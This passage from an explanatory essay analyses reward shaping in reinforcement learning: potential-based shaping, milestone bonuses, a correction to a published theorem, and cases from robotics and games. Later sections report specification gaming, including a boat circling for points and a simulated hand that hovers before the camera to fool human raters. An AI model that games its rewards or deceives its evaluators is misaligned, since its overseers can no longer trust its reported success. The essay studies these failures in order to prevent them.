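If potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best, it can help only by changing how quickly the agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a Q-learner that stores its value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and giving no extra rewards.

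A comparison of two learners in the key-and-door task shows why. The shaped learner starts with every estimate at zero. The unshaped learner receives only the task reward, but its estimates start at 2 for every state where the agent has taken the key and not yet opened the door. When the shaped learner picks up the key, it receives a bonus of 1.8 and moves its estimate for that action from zero towards 1.8. The unshaped learner receives nothing for picking up the key, but its best estimate in the next state is 2, so it also moves its estimate from zero towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

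On the next step, both learners carry the key across the room. The shaped learner receives −0.2 and moves its estimate from 0 towards −0.2, while the unshaped learner moves its estimate from 2 towards 1.8, so both estimates change by the same amount. Wiewiora proves by induction that the changes stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their estimates in any state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action.

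The learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values rather than by their absolute size. The greedy policy does this, as do the most common ways of exploring, such as taking the greedy action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence does not extend to potentials that change during training, because no choice of initial values can reproduce their effect.

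The effect of initial values fades as the agent learns. Suppose the agent often picks up the key but never finds the exit. In the unshaped learner, the estimates beyond the key start at 2, and each update moves one of them towards 0.9 times the best estimate in the next state. Without any reward, these estimates fall towards zero, and so does the estimate for picking up the key. The shaped learner's preference for the key fades in the same way. By contrast, an agent that keeps its bonus would go on fetching the key however many times it then failed to find the exit.

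Badly chosen initial values can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates start below their true values, but grows only polynomially if they start above them in a deterministic environment. Optimistic estimates help because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries something else.

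The choice between the two milestone potentials can therefore affect exploration, even though the optimal policies are the same. With the version that rises from 0 to 2, each fruitless step after the milestone reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, so a greedy learner moves on to actions it has not tried. With the version that rises from −2 to 0, each step before the milestone adds 0.2, so actions the learner has already tried look better than untried ones, which could delay the discovery of the milestone.

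Grześ reports that, according to Ng and colleagues, the best potential is the task's own optimal value function. The shaped Q-value is then zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action. A learner that starts with all its estimates at zero is already right about the best actions and only has to learn that the others are worse. In the key-and-door task with its ten-step route, this potential would be 3.9 at the start, 5.3 just after the key and 7.3 just after the door, and it would rise with every step in between. The milestone potential is flat between milestones, so it gives no guidance there about which way to walk.

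Even an excellent potential may not help some algorithms. R-max builds a map of the environment, plans with it, and assumes that anything it hasn't explored is extremely valuable. Grześ shows that potentials on states it has already explored don't affect where it explores next. Only potentials on unexplored states can guide it, and his proof requires those to be zero or higher.

### Why complete returns cancel the bonus

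A2C and PPO belong to a family called policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of these, the program waits until the episode ends and works out the return Gₜ that followed each action. It then changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions followed by high returns therefore become more common.

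With potential-based shaping and a final potential of zero, the return Gₜ becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). The potential acts only as a baseline, meaning that subtracting it can make updates more or less noisy but does not change the average update. This is because the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's actions is the sum of π(a | s) × ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s), which simplifies to the sum of ∇π(a | s). That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

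Suppose that in the six-step episode the agent picks up the key on the third step and then runs out of time without finding the exit. Counted from the third step, the extra rewards come to 1.8 − 0.18 − 0.162 − 1.458 = 0, so picking up the key receives no credit. Counted from any of the three later steps, they total −2 whatever action the agent took, because Φ was 2 when it acted. An agent that has never found the exit therefore learns nothing from this episode about the value of the key.

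Many programs already subtract a learned estimate of the state's value from the return. Once that estimate has adjusted to the shaping, both it and the return are lower by Φ(s), so the difference between them is unchanged, including its noise. Shaping can still make a difference if the program uses value estimates in place of the later part of the return. Those estimates take time to adjust, and until they do, the shaping acts much like a choice of initial values. Molinghen and Lenaerts's agents, which learned much faster with shaping, used a form of Q-learning that relies on such estimates.

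Some methods, including some for training language-model agents, give the whole episode a single score, which loses the milestone information. The bonus changes that score only by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from the same start and is zero if the potential begins at zero. An attempt that fails after reaching five of six milestones therefore scores the same as one that reaches none. To distinguish between them, the designer has to let the agent keep some of the bonus and give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

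### When the agent can safely keep the bonus

Kept bonuses leave the best policy unchanged in the deterministic tasks for which Zhai and colleagues proved their shortest-path result. In these tasks, the agent has to pass one-way milestones in a fixed order, and each milestone is a single state. The bonus therefore only makes the agent's next destination more valuable. If the agent reaches the next milestone in *k* steps, receives a bonus *b* there, and can expect a value of *V* from then on, its return is γ^(k−1)(b + γV). The amount in brackets is the same for every route to the milestone, so the agent does best by taking the shortest route, as it would if *b* were zero.

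The argument fails if the agent can reach the same milestone in more than one state. Suppose either of two keys opens the only door and the agent earns 2 for the first key it takes. It can take the nearer key with its second action and reach the exit with its twelfth, or take the other key with its sixth action and reach the exit with its eleventh. With only the exit reward of 10, the second plan has the higher discounted return, 3.49 against 3.14. With the kept bonus, the first plan has the higher return, 4.94 against 4.67, because the agent collects the 2 sooner. The bonus therefore changes the best policy even though the agent must take a key to reach the exit. A bonus can also change the best policy if the task has other rewards along the way, since the agent might miss them by hurrying to the milestone.

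Zhai and colleagues argue that one-way milestones are more practical than potential functions, which they say usually need a neural network to approximate them and extra engineering to make the approximation work. This objection is reasonable for a potential that estimates how close the agent is to the goal, but weak for a milestone potential, because a program that can detect a milestone and record that the agent has reached it already has everything needed to calculate Φ.

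## Which milestones lead an agent away from the goal?

Milestone bonuses mislead an agent in four situations: the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly, the bonus lies on a worse route to the goal, collecting the bonus puts the goal out of reach, or the easiest way to collect it lowers the agent's chance of reaching the goal. In each situation, the rewards may make the wrong behaviour optimal, or learning may stall before the agent finds the right behaviour.

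### Wrong rewards and unfinished learning

A bonus changes the optimum if the policy with the highest total reward is no longer the best one for the task. The spare key in the earlier example does this when the exit is worth 10, so even an agent that learns perfectly will make the detour. Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that novelty bonuses carry the same risk.

If the exit reward were 20, the direct route would be worth 14.58 and the detour 13.61, so the direct route would be optimal, as intended. But an agent may still fetch the key for a long time. If it has only ever reached the exit by way of the key, its estimates are high for the detour and still close to zero for the direct route. It keeps taking the detour until exploration has led it along the direct route often enough to correct the estimates.

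Calculating the return of each behaviour under the rewards as written often shows whether the agent has settled too early on a poor behaviour or the rewards have changed which behaviour is optimal. Where that is too difficult, longer training gives a clue. It tends to fix premature settling, but if the optimum has changed, it makes the agent pursue the wrong behaviour more reliably.

*The many faces of optimism* (2008) compared several exploration methods in a maze where an agent can settle too early for a smaller reward. The agent starts near one corner of a 50-by-50 grid and can earn 1,000 at the opposite corner, but each of the other two corners holds a decoy goal worth 500. The decoys are part of the task rather than added bonuses, but they can mislead a learner in the same way. Learners that acted at random 40% of the time took 43,000 steps on average to reach 95% of the maximum reward,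 while learners with a bonus for trying actions they had not taken recently took 27,000. To reach 99.8%, the two methods took almost the same time, at 68,000 and 69,000 steps. These averages cover only the learners that reached each mark, so they understate how much the decoys slowed learning.

### Bonuses the agent can collect again

Zhai and colleagues give a minimal example of a repeatable bonus on a grid of four squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, with a subgoal to its right and the exit below the subgoal. It earns 10 for reaching the exit and 100 every time it arrives at the subgoal. If it walks into a wall while on the subgoal, it stays there, and this counts as another arrival.

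With γ at 0.9, staying on the subgoal forever is worth 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Leaving for the exit is worth 10, so the agent keeps walking into the wall for as long as the episode lasts. Further training can't help, because the agent's value estimates are already correct.

The paper's figure for this example shows value iteration finishing after two sweeps, with a value of 100 for the subgoal. But the paper's update rule gives 100 after one sweep, 190 after two and 271 after three, with the value approaching 1,000. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since 100 is already more than 10, but it matters when choosing a safe bonus. The bonus has to be below 1, rather than below 10 as it would if staying were worth only one bonus.

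The same sum gives a general rule for a subgoal next to the exit. Collecting a bonus of *b* at every step forever is worth b/(1 − γ), and leaving is worth the exit reward B, so the agent leaves only if *b* is less than (1 − γ)B. This limit falls as γ rises. With γ at 0.99 and an exit reward of 10, a repeatable bonus has to be below 0.1. The limit also falls with distance, because the agent discounts a more distant exit reward. If the exit is ten steps from the subgoal and γ is 0.9, the limit for the same exit reward is about 0.39.

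A milestone reward of 100 would do no harm on this grid. The agent would earn it only the first time it reached the subgoal, so it would go on to the exit for a total of 109. The problem in the example therefore comes from repeating the bonus, even though the bonus is ten times the exit reward.

Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small relative to the final one, and cite OpenAI's rewards for Dota 2 as an example. The agent earned 5 for winning the game, while the repeatable rewards for gold and experience were all 0.006 or less. But before discounting, about 830 rewards of 0.006 equal the reward for winning, so a designer needs to consider the total an agent could collect by repeating an event, as well as the reward for each repetition.

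The same researchers also trained Q-learning agents on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the agent wins by eating every food pellet and loses if the single ghost catches it. The ghost always took the shortest path towards the agent. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The researchers varied the reward for eating a pellet, which the agent could collect only once per pellet, and in one version they added a reward for each move the agent survived. The table shows the share of test games that the agents won.

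| Reward per pellet | Reward per move survived | 500 training episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The pellet rewards sped up early learning and did no visible harm later, even when one pellet earned as much as winning. This is expected of mandatory milestones, since the player has to eat every pellet to win. Adding the survival reward cut the win rate after 2,500 episodes from 98.4% to 12.9%. Agents with no added rewards won 96.0% of their games, so in this case adding a reward that sounds sensible was much worse than adding none. Each figure averages 1,000 games from only ten training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed, but the gap is too large to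 be explained by differences between runs.

Zhai and colleagues observe that the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and that the ghost eventually caught it. It is less clear whether the survival reward changed the optimal policy. If the agent is next to the last pellet, eating it earns about 11, while dodging the ghost forever would earn a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 if γ is 0.8 and 20 if γ is 0.95. Dodging is better only if γ is above roughly 0.9 and the agent can escape the ghost indefinitely. The paper doesn't state γ for this experiment.

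The results seem to reflect unfinished learning, at least in part. The agents lost most of their games, so they had learned neither to win nor to stay alive. Their win rate was still rising, from 2.2% after 1,500 episodes to 7.7% after 2,000 and 12.9% after 2,500. The agents earned a point for every move that didn't end in capture, which plausibly slowed learning by raising their value estimates for useful and useless moves alike and making the rarer rewards for pellets and wins harder to pick out. Much longer training would show whether the agents eventually recover.

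### Bonuses on a longer route

An optional milestone can lead an agent to take a longer route even if the agent can collect the bonus only once. Zhai and colleagues tested this in the 4-Door maze. The shortest of its three routes takes 12 steps and has the fewest locked doors, while the longest has at least three locked doors. As in 3-Door, all the agents earned 2 for each key and each door. One group earned 10 for reaching the exit, and the other earned 1,000.

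The table gives averages over 100 separately trained Q-learning agents per group at each stage of training.

| Training episodes | Steps, exit worth 10 | Bonus total, exit worth 10 | Steps, exit worth 1,000 | Bonus total, exit worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| 350 | 22.7 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
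| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

With an exit reward of 10, the bonuses led every agent to end up on a 24-step route, twice as long as necessary, that collected all six of them. Almost all the agents had been able to reach the exit since episode 150, so the bonuses didn't stop them from finishing.

Because of discounting, a larger exit reward widens the difference in value between a short route and a long one. With γ at 0.9, the exit reward keeps 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of its value on a 12-step route and 0.9²³, or 8.9%, on a 24-step route. An exit reward of 10 is therefore worth 3.14 on the short route and 0.89 on the long one, a difference of 2.25. An exit reward of 1,000 is worth 313.8 and 88.6, a difference of 225.

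The long route is better under the rewards as written if its six bonuses are worth at least 2.25 more than the short route's two, which depends on when the agent collects them. Suppose the short route's bonuses come on steps 4 and 8, and the long route's on steps 3, 6, 10, 13, 17 and 20. After discounting, they are worth 2.41 and 4.78, a difference of 2.37, so the long route is slightly better. The agents' behavior during training also suggests that the optimum had changed. Between episodes 350 and 3,150, their average route lengthened from 22.7 steps to 24.0, and their bonus total rose.

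With an exit reward of 1,000, the short route is clearly optimal, because all six bonuses together come to only 12, which can't make up for a loss of 225. Yet after 150 episodes these agents behaved almost exactly like the other group, taking 22.5 steps and collecting 11.1 in bonuses. This was premature settling, which further training largely corrected, although most of the agents needed more than 750 episodes to switch to the short route.

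After 3,150 episodes, some agents still hadn't learned the best policy. The average of 12.23 steps and standard deviation of 0.42 are possible only if 77 agents took 12 steps and 23 took 13. The bonus totals split the same way, with 77 agents collecting two bonuses and 23 collecting three. Presumably the 23 agents each took the extra step to collect an extra bonus, perhaps by picking up a key they didn't need. That bonus is worth only 2, while the extra step lowers the discounted exit reward by about 31.

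The agent follows the bonuses at first because their effect has fewer steps to travel back than the exit's. In Zhai and colleagues' example of value iteration on a small grid, a greedy agent follows a chain of bonuses after one or two sweeps and, given suitable rewards, can switch to the shortest path from the third sweep onwards. Until the agent has learned the value of the exit along the short route, it can't detect how much return it loses by following the bonuses.

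An exit reward of 1,000 was much larger than this maze required. Even if an agent could collect all six bonuses in its first six steps, they would be worth only 9.4, so the 12-step route would beat the 24-step route for any exit reward above about 42. Zhai and colleagues tested only two values, so their results don't show whether a reward just above the minimum would keep agents on the 24-step route longer.

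The deep Q-network, A2C and PPO also chose the shortest successful route when the exit was worth 1,000 and a longer route with more bonuses when the exit was worth 10. This suggests that the problem is not limited to learners that store their estimates in a table.

### How large can the bonus be?

Zhai and colleagues' theorem on optional milestones limits the ratio of the exit reward to the bonus so that the agent always heads for the nearest milestone. Because the agent can't revisit milestones, it eventually runs out of them and reaches the exit. As noted earlier, one of the theorem's two ranges is empty. The proof shows where the error is and how to correct it.

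Let *b* be the bonus, B the exit reward and *h* the smallest number of steps between two milestones or between a milestone and the exit. Once value iteration has run for at least *d* sweeps, a state *d* steps from its nearest milestone is worth at least γ^(d−1)b. A state one step further from its nearest milestone can be worth at most

γ^d b + γ^(d+h) b + γ^(d+2h) b + …,

except that the last term has B in place of *b* if the route ends at the exit. If the first amount is always larger, stepping towards the nearest milestone always beats stepping away from it.

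The largest possible value of the second state depends on the exit reward. If B/b is below 1/(1 − γ^h), collecting more milestones is always better than exiting, so the largest possible value is that of an endless chain of milestones, γ^d b/(1 − γ^h). This is at most γ^(d−1)b if γ + γ^h is at most 1. With γ at 0.9, γ^h must therefore be at most 0.1. Since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098, h must be at least 22 steps, the minimum mentioned earlier.

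If B/b is above 1/(1 − γ^h), the bound comes from a single milestone followed as soon as possible by the exit, worth γ^d b + γ^(d+h) B. This is no more than γ^(d−1)b if B/b is at most (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h). The argument therefore covers ratios in the range

1/(1 − γ^h) < B/b < (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h).

The theorem offers this range for cases where γ + γ^h is greater than 1. For the range to contain any numbers, its lower end has to be below its upper end. Multiplying out the denominators turns that requirement into

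γ^(1+h) < (1 − γ)(1 − γ^h) = 1 − γ − γ^h + γ^(1+h).

The term γ^(1+h) cancels from both sides, leaving γ + γ^h < 1, so the range is empty in exactly the cases for which the theorem offers it. Zhai, Baek and colleagues give the same two ranges in the 2022 journal version. In its proof, they claim that the lower end is smaller than the upper end when γ + γ^h > 1, but it is larger.

The rest of the argument for the second range is sound, and it doesn't depend on the condition γ + γ^h > 1. The range belongs with the case where γ + γ^h is below 1, and there it extends the theorem by allowing any ratio up to (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h). With γ at 0.9, the limit rises only from 1.11 to 1.13 for milestones 22 steps apart, but from 1.01 to 7.5 for milestones 40 steps apart. The corrected limit is also more plausible because it rises as milestones get further apart, while the published one falls towards 1. A more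 distant exit should distract the agent less from the nearest milestone.

Even the corrected theorem doesn't apply to milestones fewer than 22 steps apart at this discount factor. The keys and doors in 4-Door are much closer together than that. The exit reward was 5 or 500 times the bonus, yet nearly every agent reached the exit after 150 episodes. Designers therefore can't use the condition to tell good bonuses from bad ones in mazes of this kind.

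A second theorem in the same paper is more useful for predicting detours. It gives the conditions under which an agent that can reach the exit without passing another milestone will go straight there. When the exit reward is fairly large, which is the case that matters here, the main condition is that going directly to the exit is worth more than collecting the nearest bonus and reaching the exit *h* steps later.

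The spare key, two actions away and another four from the exit, fits this case. The direct route is better if 0.729B is greater than 1.8 + 0.590B, so the exit reward B must be more than about 13, or 6.5 times the bonus. An exit reward of 10 is therefore too small, while 20 is large enough.

### Milestones that close off the goal

An agent can also reach a milestone in a way that leaves it unable to finish the task. Zhai and colleagues exclude this case in their theory by assuming that the agent can reach the exit from every state. That assumption fails in many tasks, because an agent can use up a resource it needs later or lock itself in.

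Suppose a key breaks after opening one door, and a room has two locked doors, a near one to a cupboard and a far one to the exit. The agent earns 2 for opening either door and 10 for reaching the exit, with a discount factor of 0.9 per action. Once it holds the key, it can open the near door with its second action, for a return of 1.8. Or it can open the far door with its fifth action and reach the exit with its ninth, for a return of 2 × 0.9⁴ + 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 5.62.

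The best policy is still to use the far door, but the agent will probably discover the near one first. At the moment of decision, its value estimate for opening the near door soon approaches 1.8, while it has not yet learned that the far door is worth anything. From then on, the greedy action at every step is to go back to the near door. To open the far door in five direct actions, the agent has to pick each one at random, against its preference. If it has five available actions and acts at random 10% of the time, it picks the right one with a probability of 2% at each step, so it completes the sequence about once in 310 million attempts.

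Zhai and colleagues used an 80% exploration rate in their mazes, at which the same five actions would occur about once in 9,500 attempts. Their agents therefore had an unusually good chance of escaping an inferior habit. An agent with a more common exploration rate might have taken much more time to abandon the longer route in 4-Door, although it would also have formed different estimates.

The dead end can become the true optimum if the exit is far enough away. If the agent in this example needs 30 or more actions to reach the exit through the far door, that route is worth less than 1.8 and the cupboard is the better choice under the rewards as written. Discounting lowers the exit's value so much that 2 points a few steps sooner are worth more.

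A milestone detector that registers only that the agent has opened a door can't distinguish the cupboard door from the far door. The far door is the only one the agent must open to reach the goal, so a bonus for opening that door alone would remove the incentive to open the cupboard.

### Necessary milestones reached in the wrong way

Even a mandatory milestone can mislead an agent if some ways of reaching it prepare the agent better for the rest of the task than others. In the earlier example with two keys, the difference was in timing, since taking the nearer key meant a longer walk to the exit. In tasks that involve chance, the same problem can arise even without discounting.

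In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent has to take a key from a shelf and use it to reach the exit. With method A, the agent snatches the key. It always gets the key but often bends it, so it reaches the exit only 30% of the time. With method B, the agent lifts the key carefully. It drops the key out of reach half the time but reaches the exit in 40% of all attempts. The reward for reaching the exit is 10, the bonus for getting the key is 3, and γ is 1.

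| Method | Gets the key | Reaches the exit | Expected task reward | Expected total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (snatch) | 100% | 30% | 3 | 6 |
| B (lift carefully) | 50% | 40% | 4 | 5.5 |

Method B is better at the task, but the bonus makes method A optimal because A gains the full 3 points from it, while B gains only 1.5 on average. The agent never succeeds without the key, so a designer who checked only whether the milestone was necessary would miss this problem.

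A bonus greater than 2 changes the choice from method B to method A. Method A gets the key 50 percentage points more often, so a bonus of *b* gives it an advantage of 0.5b. Method B reaches the exit 10 percentage points more often, which is worth 1. With the potential-based version of the bonus, method B would still be better, by 4 to 3. In general, the risk is greatest where methods differ a lot in how often they reach the milestone but only a little in how often they complete the task.

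A bonus too small to change which method is best can still make that method harder to find. With a bonus of 1, method A is worth 4 and method B is worth 4.5, so method B is still best, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.5. Results vary widely between attempts, so an agent has to average over many of them to detect a gap that small. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the agent needs about 180 attempts with each method with the task reward alone, and about 790 with the bonus added. Before then, it may well settle on method A, especially since the bonus gives method A a lead before the agent has ever reached the exit.

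Penalties on necessary steps can be even more damaging, because they may make the agent avoid the goal altogether. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the only way to an exit worth 10 leads across a square with a negative reward. From that square, the exit is three steps away and worth 8.1. From the square before it, the exit is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, before subtracting the penalty. The agent still gains by crossing if the penalty is 1, but a penalty of 10 would leave it 2.71 worse off than standing still, so it never reaches the exit.

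## What happened when robots and game agents were trained this way?

Most of the best-known failures of added rewards come from rewards that the agent could collect repeatedly. Giving each reward only once would have stopped a bicycle from going in circles, a soccer player from tapping the ball endlessly and a racing boat from hitting the same three targets. It would not have stopped a robot arm from flipping over a brick that it should have lifted, because that reward was given for the wrong event. Successes are harder to attribute to the added rewards, because designers usually helped their agents in other ways too.

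### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that passes each reward back over several earlier steps at once. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

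A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, far from the goal, gets about 100 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. The agent earned rewards for moving closer and lost nothing for moving away, so every lap increased its return without bringing it any nearer to the goal.

In a 2016 lecture on the work of Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen illustrated the problem with four positions in a row and a goal just beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives 1. The agent can therefore always increase its total reward by making another round trip before it reaches the goal.

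The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a reward of 2, but a move back now earns −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

A one-time reward could also have stopped the circling, but the designer would first have to decide which event to reward, because riding towards the goal is continuous and doesn't happen at a single moment. One option is to reward a metre of progress only if it brings the bicycle closer to the goal than it has been at any point in the episode. A second lap of the same circle would then earn nothing. The agent's state would have to include its closest distance to the goal so far, for the same reason that an agent collecting keys needs completion flags.

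Randløv and Alstrøm went on to train an agent that could both balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They attributed the agent's earlier circling to the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal. Ng and colleagues later traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

Ng and colleagues also tried out potentials based on milestones. Their agent had to collect four numbered flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal. Each step cost 1, there was no discounting, and the state recorded which flags the agent had collected. One of their potentials was

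Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where *n* is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The potential is −0.9t at the start and rises by 0.2t with each flag, to −0.1t after the fourth. If the goal has a potential of zero, reaching it adds the last 0.1t. Every route that finishes the task therefore collects the same total of 0.9t.

Without discounting, this potential subtracts no reward between flags, so in a successful episode it gives the same rewards as a set of one-time bonuses. The two schemes differ only if the agent can end an episode without finishing. Ng and colleagues compared both this potential and a more finely tuned one against no shaping. Klassen concluded from their experiments that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find useful bonuses in practice.

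### A soccer player that kept touching the ball

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot soccer player whose designers rewarded it for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The agent learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it continually without ever trying to score. Parr gives no figures for the rewards, and the account is second-hand. In the same lecture, Parr says the bicycle agent earned a bonus for balancing, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm describe a bonus for riding towards the goal, so details of the soccer case may have changed in the retelling too.

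Suppose an agent earns 1 for scoring a goal and 0.01 for touching the ball, and can touch the ball ten times a second. By vibrating against the ball, it earns as much every ten seconds as it would from a goal, without having to beat opponents or risk missing.

Rewarding only the agent's first touch would have removed its reason to vibrate, but a one-time bonus suits soccer poorly. An agent that takes a key usually keeps it, whereas a team wins and loses the ball many times in a match, and winning it back is as useful in the last minute as in the first. After its first touch, a player would get no more reward for going for the ball. A potential that is higher when the team has the ball would solve this, because the team would receive a reward each time it won the ball and a penalty each time it lost it.

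In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller instead kept rewarding repeated kicks but limited their total value. They built a team for the simulator league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. They used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by recombining and altering the more successful ones in each generation. This isn't reinforcement learning, but it has the same difficulty with sparse rewards. Andre and Teller expected that a search guided only by goals and wins would almost never find a program that could score.

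Teams therefore earned credit for simpler achievements, weighted so that each one counted more than all those before it. A lower score was better. The table shows how much each part could change a player's score.

| Achievement | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball near the opponents' goal | 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | 1 |
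| Scoring goals | 1 per goal, up to 10 |
| Winning rather than losing | 30 |

A player's kicking score improved each time it kicked the ball and worsened when it missed a chance to kick. But the kicking score had a fixed maximum, so no number of kicks could outweigh a goal. Once a team could score goals, smaller achievements such as kicking the ball had almost no effect on which programs survived.

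This ordering depends on adding up the score at the end of a match. A reinforcement learner that discounts later rewards could prefer the kicks. With γ at 0.99, a goal worth 1 that is 500 steps away has a present value of about 0.007, less than a single kick worth 0.01. The simulator's players acted every 100 milliseconds, so 500 steps is only 50 seconds of play. A designer who copied these numbers would need either a γ much closer to 1 or smaller rewards for kicking.

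Andre and Teller report no comparison with a team that evolved without the small scores, and their teams had other help. The first generation started with simple hand-written routines for running to the ball and kicking it, which took about two hours to write. Teams also had to score at each stage before moving to a harder one, first on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players who stood still and kicked any ball that came near, and then against the 1997 champions from Humboldt University. Only teams that scored against the champions played one another in a tournament. Any of these measures could account for much of the progress.

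### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

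The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

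*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review of cases in which agents satisfy the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose, describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, as shaping can if it isn't potential-based. But OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing the race that the targets could have distorted. The score was the entire reward, and circling was a very good way to maximise it.

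If a designer turned the points for targets in CoastRunners into potential-based shaping, circling would no longer earn anything. But if there were no other reward, neither would finishing the race, and every policy would be equally good. The designer would first have to add a reward for finishing, because policy invariance is useful only if the task reward already expresses what the designer wants.

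Rewarding each target only once would have ended the circling, because the agent could have gotten no more reward in the lagoon after hitting the three targets there. The agent might even have done something like racing, since other targets lie along the route and discounting would favor reaching them quickly. But it would still have had no reason to cross the finish line after hitting the last target it could reach.

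OpenAI suggested three other remedies but did not report testing any of them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish. It could learn from people's ratings of its episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or it could infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, most of which reward finishing. But OpenAI noted that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a setting where it is dangerous.

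Human feedback has weaknesses too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human ratings. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the evaluator thought it had succeeded. Another simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, exploited a flaw in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Neither case involves a milestone, so a rule about how often to give milestone rewards would not have helped.

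### A robot arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent controlled six joints in the arm and three fingers. Each episode lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 equal steps. They used an extension of DDPG, which learns Q-values for continuous movements and uses them to improve a policy network.

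The arm could learn each half of the task without any added reward. Popov and colleagues trained some agents only to lift the brick and others only to stack a brick that was already in the gripper. The first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 episodes for lifting and 1,300 for stacking. These results depended heavily on updating the networks 40 times for every step the arm took. With one update per step, the agents made no visible progress on stacking in a million steps, or more than 6,600 episodes.

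When the arm had to do both parts in one episode, the reward for stacking was no longer enough. Popov and colleagues compared four reward designs, with ten agents per condition. They repeated the comparison with some episodes starting with the brick already in the gripper.

| Reward design | Rewards | Bricks always start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
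| Stacking only | 1 for stacked bricks | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp | Adds 0.25 for a lifted brick | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learn the full task |
| Reach and grasp | Also adds 0.125 for fingers close to the brick | Learns to grasp much sooner, but goes no further | Better results |
| Full | Also adds rewards that rise as the fingers approach the brick and as the arm carries it to the other one | Learns the full task | Learns the full task faster and more reliably |

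An extra reward for reaching the first brick helped the arm grasp it but did not help with the rest of the task. The arm learned to stack only when the designers also rewarded it for bringing the first brick close to the second, a step that had previously earned no extra reward.

Zhai and colleagues cite this work as an example of one-time rewards for subgoals, but the arm seems to have received its rewards on every step. Popov and colleagues report that a policy that reliably completes the task has an average return above 100, whereas one-time rewards of 0.125, 0.25 and 1 would total only 1.375. The arm must therefore have received the stacking reward again on each step after it stacked the bricks, and the researchers' account of their failures implies that it also received the grasping reward repeatedly.

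In one of those failures, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and an attempt to stack it takes ten steps without any reward. If the arm keeps holding, it earns 25. A successful attempt earns 1 on each of the remaining 90 steps, and a failed one earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time.

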